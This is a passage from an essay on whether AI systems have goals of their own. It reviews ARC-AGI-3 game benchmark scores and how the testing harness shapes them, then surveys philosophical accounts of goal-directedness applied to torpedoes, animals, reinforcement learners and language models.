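The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence for AI, released a set of such games in March 2026, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent has to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, so they avoid the association that seems to have distracted GPT-OSS-20B. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved completely.

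The designers also tried to exclude success by luck. Apart from some easy opening levels, random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The restless searching that freed James's frog would therefore rarely work here. The score for a level penalises wandering as well:

S = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed, and a is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent for the level. One that takes fewer actions than the human gets a small bonus, which the designers cap. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first level makes up only a fifteenth of the total.

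The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, so it had hardly begun to solve the games. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as a person, would have scored about 1.7 per cent.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, beating the previous record of 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

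### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between turns. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

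| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra had less memory on the first harness, and even with maximum reasoning effort it did worse there than it did on the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of dropping it raised the model's score on the easier public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score was too low, but ARC Prize's measurements of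 Astra show a difference in the same direction.

The 99.9 per cent is therefore a real result, but it is not comparable with scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as TNW itself had in its first report. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't separate results by harness, so these figures can't be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent either. Other models from the same autumn scored near the bottom, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap, but it would still be a mistake to treat either GPT-OSS-20B or the leading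 models as typical of language-model agents.

The harness also affects what we should count as the agent. Astra's network was the same in both conditions, but only one condition let it keep the reasoning it had used to work out how a game behaved. So whether "Astra" has an internal model that lasts from one turn to the next depends partly on the software around the network.

### What Astra carries from turn to turn

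A player can't see all the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game on any one screen. An agent that uses a rule it discovered ten moves earlier must have kept some record of it, so success in these games is better evidence of an internal model than success in a fully visible maze. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. If it had relied mainly on trial and error, it would probably have needed more actions than people did.

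On the Standard harness, researchers can read part of that record in the model's notes. ARC Prize found that the notes contained object positions, the effects of the controls and multi-step plans. In one game, Astra's notes included a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. With a different harness that let it write and run programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for fighting, for predicting the guards' patrols and for checking its predictions against what happened. Those programs are models in Craik's sense, although they are stored in files and not in the network.

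The scores are less informative about detours. Doing well on many different games shows plasticity. A player also often has to change course when an action has an unexpected result, but the benchmark does not measure this separately. A closer equivalent of a detour test would close one passage after the agent finishes a level, then have it play the level again. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

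The leading models may also have practised on similar puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Anthropic could have trained the model on games of the same kind, although there is no evidence that it used the test games themselves. On a private set of puzzle games designed by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when one of these games combined rules in a less familiar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. An agent that has practised on similar games must still work out each new one, but its high score is a less reliable guide to how it would handle a different kind of problem.

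Astra's notes could also allow the kind of causal test that is missing for GPT-OSS-20B's map. On the Standard harness, an experimenter could change one entry between turns to record that a control shortens a mechanism when it actually lengthens it. If Astra uses its notes, it should then choose that control when it needs to shorten the mechanism, at least until it notices the mistake. ARC Prize does not report trying this test, which would not require access to the model's internals.

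## Is the goal the machine's own, its maker's or the observer's?

GPT-OSS-20B navigated written mazes to the square marked G, but it isn't obvious whose goal that was. The researchers typed the goal into the prompt, the model chose the moves, and a reader of the results would naturally say that the model was trying to reach G. Philosophers and scientists have variously located goals in the maker, the machine and the observer. They disagree mainly about what makes a goal belong to something, and less about what such systems do.

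### What people see

In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider named equifinality as the cue by which people see intention. A falling stone doesn't follow your foot when you move it, but a person determined to tread on your foot does, and you soon conclude that they mean to. Researchers use equifinality as evidence that a system has a goal. If Heider was right, it also gives anyone who watches the impression of a goal, and the evidence and the impression are easy to confuse.

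Young children seem to see goals without thinking about minds. Chiara Brozzo, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), describes a proposal by the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra that one-year-olds interpret movement by taking a "teleological stance". A child who takes this stance connects a series of movements with an outcome and the constraints of the situation. The child can recognise that going round a wall is a sensible way for a figure to reach a ball behind it, but that going straight is more sensible if there is no wall. The child doesn't have to suppose that the figure wants the ball, just as an adult can understand one billiard ball setting another in motion without supposing that either wants anything.

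Brozzo thinks that understanding an action sometimes takes more than this, but less than attributing a full intention. She also points out that a mechanical arm's movements can be directed at picking up a teacup without any mental state that represents the cup. An observer can therefore see movements as directed without believing that there is a mind behind them. The observer can also be wrong that they are directed, because an animator can make a drawn square go round a drawn wall.

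### A bias that groups unlike things together

Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may have nothing in common except that they look purposeful to us. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's change into a frog and an immune system's production of T cells work in quite different ways. Psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, perhaps because the tendency helped their ancestors survive. Scientists and philosophers may share this tendency. If so, they grouped these processes together because each one looks purposeful, and "goal-directed" describes our reaction to the processes more than a feature of them.

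Okasha offers this only as an alternative to his inner-representation account, and it applies to the group, not to each member. Salmon and tadpoles may have nothing important in common even though a particular salmon really is heading for its stream. A bias toward seeing goals also doesn't show that the goals are never there, just as the false alarms of someone who jumps at every rustle in the grass don't show that there are no snakes.

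The ethologist David McFarland claimed that even human behaviour is not goal-directed. He thought natural selection had given us the delusion that our own actions, as well as other people's, have goals. Okasha attributes this view to McFarland's apparent disbelief in mental representations of any kind, so anyone who accepts that people represent things has little reason to share it. Okasha's own suggestion seems to require that some goals are real, because it explains the impression of goal-directedness by a resemblance to the behaviour of someone consciously trying to do something.

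### Goals that help an observer predict

Dennett holds that a goal is real to the extent that attributing it helps us predict behaviour, which is a less dismissive version of the observer's answer. He sees no sharp distinction between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right about this, but adds that some cases can still fall clearly on one side. Noon is clearly day, for example, even though no exact moment separates day from night. Okasha also notes that no experiment could distinguish a system that really had intentions from one that behaved in every respect as if it did.

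On this view the observer cannot attribute just any goal. Biologists often treat an organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce, and Okasha argues that this works only because nearly all of its traits evolved to serve that one end. He calls this unity of purpose. One of his examples where it is missing is an ant infected with a parasite, the liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that the ant was trying to survive would correctly predict that it looks for food, but would fail to predict the climb, which serves the fluke rather than the ant.

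Rajcic and Søgaard use Dennett's approach to argue against measuring goal-directedness objectively. In their view, if several descriptions of an agent each predict well in their own contexts, all of them are equally valid. A measure of goal-directedness then reflects a relation between the system and a researcher's model of it, not an underlying property of the system. They add that researchers who look for intentional behaviour will find it.

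They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star when she is on her way to Venus. If the surroundings help determine the goal, even a complete description of the mouse's brain would not fully specify its goal.

One way to test their thesis is to have two observers who disagree about a goal run an experiment. If one thinks a torpedo is after ships and the other thinks it is after noise, a noisy decoy will prove one of them wrong, whichever framework they prefer. The same method works on the mouse. An experimenter could offer it a yellow sponge and some white cheese, and if it ran to the sponge, "something yellow" would be a better description of its goal than "cheese".

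Successful predictions of this kind are good evidence against the view that one attribution is as good as another. They are weaker evidence against the more careful parts of the thesis, because Rajcic and Søgaard can accept every successful prediction as evidence that a description fits. No intervention can distinguish flying to the Evening Star from flying to Venus, because they are the same place. A researcher also has to choose which goals to compare, as in calculating MEG.

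Observers choose how to describe a system, but whether the description fits is a fact about the world. No measure of goal-directedness is objective in the sense of being free of the researcher's choices, and the same is true of most measurements. At least some of these measures are objective in the sense that observers who make the same choices will get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this, since they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

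They propose watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents. They acknowledge that the way people use such agents keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may soon be out of date. A simulation would also have to include interventions like the decoy.

### Organisms that cannot say what they are after

Some biologists and philosophers think that all organisms are agents, including those without nervous systems. Critics reply that attributing a goal to an organism is defensible only if natural selection favoured the behaviour for its results or the organism mentally represents the goal, which few species do. Outside these cases, they argue, the choice of goal is arbitrary. For example, if the only evidence of a stem cell's goal is what the cell ends up doing, a cell that dies must have had the goal of dying.

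Some insects that normally lay their eggs on water also lay them on car bonnets, where the eggs die. The critics argue that selection shaped the mechanism behind this behaviour when shiny flat surfaces were nearly always water, and that attributing "agency" to the insect adds nothing to that explanation.

The critics are right about any explanation that infers the goal from the outcome and then uses the goal to explain the outcome. Their objection has less force against experiments. As with the plankton and the lamps, someone could find out what attracts the insect by varying the colour or shine of a surface, then predict where it would lay eggs next, without knowing anything about its ancestors. If natural selection and mental representation were the only sources of goals, a torpedo would have no goal of its own, since it did not evolve and few people would say it has a mind.

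On Dennett's view, reaching G was GPT-OSS-20B's goal to the extent that attributing that goal to it predicts its moves. This predicts most of them, but an observer who also expected the model to be drawn to keys would predict more of them, because the model sometimes went out of its way for a key that opened nothing. If the prompt named a different destination and the model went there, "it does what the prompt asks" would predict both runs, but "it wants to reach G" would predict only one.

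### Goals that people supply

People choose what a torpedo homes in on, what temperature a thermostat maintains and what reward trains a game-playing network, and they write the prompt for a language model. One could argue that the goals therefore belong to these people rather than to the machines, just as the message in a letter belongs to its writer.

Nagel thought that artefacts could still be goal-directed. Okasha reports that, for Nagel, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, wherever that organisation came from. A torpedo assembled by chance in a scrapyard would steer towards a noise just as a factory-made one does. Nagel therefore approved of Sommerhoff's attempt to give a single account of goal-directedness in people with intentions, organisms without them, and inanimate systems. He rejected the view that conscious pursuit is the standard case, partly because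 it could not make sense of goals in the other two cases.

We don't usually think a goal stops being someone's own because it came from someone else. If a general orders a soldier to take a hill, the soldier has that goal too. The soldier does differ from the torpedo in an important way, because he has other aims that explain why he obeys, such as avoiding punishment or protecting his friends, and the torpedo has none. But this difference in how many goals each has and how they are connected doesn't show that the torpedo has no goal.

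A maker's intention can also be a poor guide to what the machine does. The CoinRun network was designed to collect the coin, but anyone who assumed it had that goal would have predicted the wrong path. The designers' intention does provide a standard for judging the network, which is why running past the coin counts as a failure. Finding out what a machine is pursuing still requires experiments.

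### Goals that come from learning

Training makes the maker's contribution less direct. A programmer chooses the reward but doesn't write the behaviour, which develops from the results of the system's actions. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy), Patrick Butlin argues that some, but not all, kinds of learning give a system goals.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state when red pellets are in front of it. It pecks at some pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learned this partly because the state indicates red pellets. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird's inner state now causes it, and does so because of what that state indicates about the world.

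Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets these conditions. During training, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 possible labels for each picture, then received the correct label and adjusted itself. Through training, a pattern of internal activity came to correlate with pictures of pandas and to produce the label "panda". Yet few people would call AlexNet an agent or say that it was pursuing anything.

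What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any way to learn that one output can be useful for a later one. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A program that learns to play video games is in a different position, because each move changes what it faces. One common method adjusts the program's estimate Q(s, a) of how good an action a is in a situation s by a fraction of

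R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose that opening a door scores 10 points and picking up its key scores nothing. Once the program has learned that opening the door is worth 10, the adjustment for picking up the key is based on 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, if γ is 0.9 and the key's estimate started at zero. The estimate for the key therefore rises, although picking up the key has never scored a point.

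After enough rounds, the program fetches keys because of what they lead to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and treats it as the criterion for agency. An agent must select its outputs as a result of learning, and that learning must respond to how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards. The table gives his verdicts on several systems.

| System | How it came to select its outputs | Agent? |
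|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | It received the correct label for each picture | No |
| Game-playing program | It received a score as it played | Yes |
| The same program after its training has ended | It learned from the score earlier | Yes |
| A network that copies the program | It received the program's move for each screen | No |
| A planner whose programmer supplied a model of the game | It calculated the best moves without learning | No |
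| A language model trained only on text | It received the correct next word | No |

Butlin compares this kind of learning with natural selection. Hearts exist because hearts in the past pumped blood and so helped animals to reproduce, and many philosophers of biology conclude that pumping blood is what a heart is supposed to do. Learning also preserves some features and changes others because of their effects. However, an effect is not a function just because it helps something persist. A gas leak can last because it poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin thinks we have more reason to talk of success and failure where feedback builds up complex abilities that reliably produce certain results.

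A programmer's choice of reward therefore doesn't make the goal any less the program's own. Similarly, a bird likes red pellets because of evolution and experience rather than by choice, but the pecking is still the bird's action.

The copying network is the hardest case for this account. It may make the same move as the original on every screen, so no test of its play would tell them apart, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent because of how each one learned. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have learned nothing. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to predict what a system will do, since the copy and the original will do the same things.

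History and prediction also give different goals for the CoinRun network. Its training strengthened moves that led to reward, so on Butlin's account its goal should be reward, which only the coin supplied. When the coin was moved, the network failed at that goal. An observer trying to predict its path would say that its goal was to move right and that it was succeeding. Butlin can accept both statements, because he says that people use "goal" in several ways and that he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind.

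### What Butlin's account implies for a prompt

Butlin's 2022 verdict on language models applies to those trained only to predict text. During that training, the model's guess at one word does not affect the next word it sees, so it can't learn to choose words for their consequences. He added that a chatbot would be capable of instrumental action if it could predict how people would respond to its replies and compare the conversations that might result.

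OpenAI trained InstructGPT with rewards for replies that people rated highly. Whether this training makes the model an agent seems to depend on what we count as one output. If each word is an output, it changes the input for the next word, and the model can learn to choose early words for the sake of the finished reply. If the whole reply is one output and the task ends there, the model resembles a gambler choosing between slot machines. Butlin doesn't generally count programs that solve that problem as agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation in which the program makes its next choice.

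Since then, developers have also trained models on tasks with many steps, where every action changes what the model sees next. These models fit Butlin's conditions much better. On his account, their goal is still not the one in the prompt, because the training covered many tasks with different instructions, and the successful outputs were alike in earning reward. A model with this history would reach G because following instructions had earned reward, much as a trained dog brings back whichever stick its owner throws.

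The account also has an odd result for smaller models trained only to imitate a larger model's answers. Such a model would be like the copying network, so Butlin would not count it as an agent even if it solved the same mazes.

### Something to keep going

Barandiaran and Rama set a stricter condition for a system to have a goal of its own. They accept that artefacts may be called goal-directed but hold that an artefact's goals come from its designer or user. In their view, a system has genuine purpose only if it has to keep itself going and could fail to do so.

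A living body has to take in energy and rebuild its parts or it will fall apart. The liver, lungs and blood vessels can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps, and the heart depends on them in turn. This mutual dependence gives the heart something it ought to do, without reference to a designer or to the animal's ancestors. Basing goals on self-maintenance also avoids treating whatever state a system ends up in as its goal, which would make death the goal of every organism.

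Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. Each repetition of a habit makes the next one more likely. They write that a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but that a large web of habits that depend on one another can form an identity that the agent's behaviour maintains. Particular goals belong to this web. In one example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The drink helps her feel at ease with people, and finding the ale and finding the glass are both means to having it. If there is no ale in the fridge, she tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café.

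The account therefore emphasizes what happens after failure. A robot that stops when its task is finished may have only reached the end of its instructions, and finishing means nothing to it. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating one programme isn't persisting in an effort to get clothes clean. By contrast, the guest who cannot find ginger ale looks elsewhere, settles for another drink or goes home disappointed, and each response affects what she does next.

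An experiment with infants illustrates how a mistake can be the agent's own. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If they must then wait a few seconds, infants between 8 and 12 months old tend to search at A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

Barandiaran and Rama, following earlier work by Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, explain the A-not-B error as a conflict inside the infant. Repeated reaching has built a habit of going to A, which competes with a short-term memory of the toy at B. Several findings fit this explanation. Infants are more likely to make the error after more rounds at A, and much less likely to make it if they are allowed to stand rather than sit for the search at B. They also don't reliably make it when the experimenter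 measures only where they look. After an unsuccessful search, they look more at the people around them, which suggests that they had expected to find the toy. The infant has failed at something it was itself trying to do, so no designer or onlooker has to supply the standard for calling this an error.

One objection is that people often pursue goals that endanger them, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Rama can partly answer this, because on their account behaviour maintains an identity and not only a body. A hunger striker may be preserving her identity as someone who does not give in. But this makes the condition harder to test. If almost anything a person does can count as maintaining some identity, we need a way to describe the identity before we see what she does.

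It is also unclear why a system must maintain itself to have a goal, even if it must do so to care about one. The torpedo compensates for currents and follows a ship that turns, and we can't predict this by assuming that it acts to survive, since it destroys itself when it succeeds. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that they accept that the torpedo is goal-directed and deny only that success or failure matters to it. The disagreement is then about whether "purpose" should mean being directed at a goal or caring about reaching it.

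Their account fairly clearly implies that a goal in a language model's prompt is not the model's own, although they do not discuss such models. If GPT-OSS-20B fails to reach G, the run ends and its weights stay the same, so its continued existence does not depend on reaching G. Within a run, the model may notice a dead end and try another corridor, which meets part of their condition about responding to failure. To meet the rest, it would need activities that depended on one another and that it could lose, and the maze would have to help keep them going. An agent that had to complete tasks to pay for its own computer would be closer, but people might still have built in that dependence without anything in the agent being organised around it.

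Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice learning a task represented their progress through it at each step. Rajcic and Søgaard, who cite this experiment, infer that an animal may reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, an experimenter might find no state that represents G inside a network, even if the network's behaviour is reliably organised around reaching G.

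### Being one system or many parts

Albantakis (2017) argues in *A Tale of Two Animats* that before we ask whether something has a goal of its own, we should ask whether there is a single thing that could have one. She compared simulated creatures, called animats, in a world 36 units high and 16 wide. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each animat's brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all simple switches.

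Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. In seven of the 13, signals passed through the brain in one direction, from sensors to motors. In the other six, some connections formed loops, so that hidden elements could affect each other. An onlooker would say that both kinds were trying to catch the small blocks, and that description would predict their behaviour perfectly.

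Albantakis thinks that this description captures her rule for selecting the animats but leaves open whether it means anything to them. She has the same doubt about reading information from a brain. Researchers decide which features of the world to look for, so what they find means something to them but may play no part in what the animat does. In a similar task, larger animats, with ten hidden elements, held only about 0.6 bits of information about the relevant features beyond what their sensors supplied, which is less than the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide.

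She therefore looks for information that the system's own parts use. One measure asks how much the present state of a part narrows down what could have come before it:

cause information = D(p(past | present state), p(past))

Here D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For example, suppose a switch turns on only if both of its inputs were on. Before we look at the switch, each of the four possible input combinations has a probability of one quarter. Only one combination is possible if the switch is on, but three are possible if it is off, so the switch constrains the past more when it is on. A similar measure covers what the part's state implies about the future.

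Albantakis then applies integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system's parts form a whole. Its quantity Φ is, roughly, the information lost when someone cuts the system at its weakest point. In a brain without loops, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. She concludes that such a brain is only a cascade of switches, and any boundary we draw around it is our own choice. In the brain with loops, two hidden elements affect each other, and Φ is greater than zero. They form a unit with its own boundary, which excludes even the animat's sensors and motors.

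Part of this argument is plausible without integrated information theory. A goal can matter to a system only if there is a system for it to matter to, and people often draw boundaries around collections of parts for their own convenience. But the claim that loops create the boundary depends on the theory, and someone who rejects the theory could draw the boundary elsewhere, for example around whatever parts work together to keep the animat catching blocks. Albantakis treats loops as necessary but not sufficient, and writes that two switches that affect each other are a long way from an agent with goals and intentions.

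Watching the animats play could not confirm the difference either, because both kinds had perfect scores. But Albantakis reports that loops became more common in a harder task that required more memory. Brains with loops can do the same work with fewer elements and connections, so evolution may favour them where the world is complicated and resources are limited. Flexible behaviour would then be some evidence of loops in an evolved animal. It would be weaker evidence in a machine whose designers can use as many parts as they like, because Albantakis accepts that a large enough brain without loops could in principle do any task.

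Albantakis wrote before language-model agents existed, and her account doesn't apply neatly to them. A language model produces each token by passing activity through its layers from first to last, without loops, but the token then becomes part of the input for the next one, which creates a loop through the text. However, her measure applies to physical parts that affect one another, so the relevant connections are those in the computer, not those in a diagram of the network. Changing the goal in the prompt wouldn't change those connections, but moving the model to a different kind of chip might. Two computers could therefore run the same model and make the same moves through the same maze, yet differ in whether they contained anything that could have a goal of its own.
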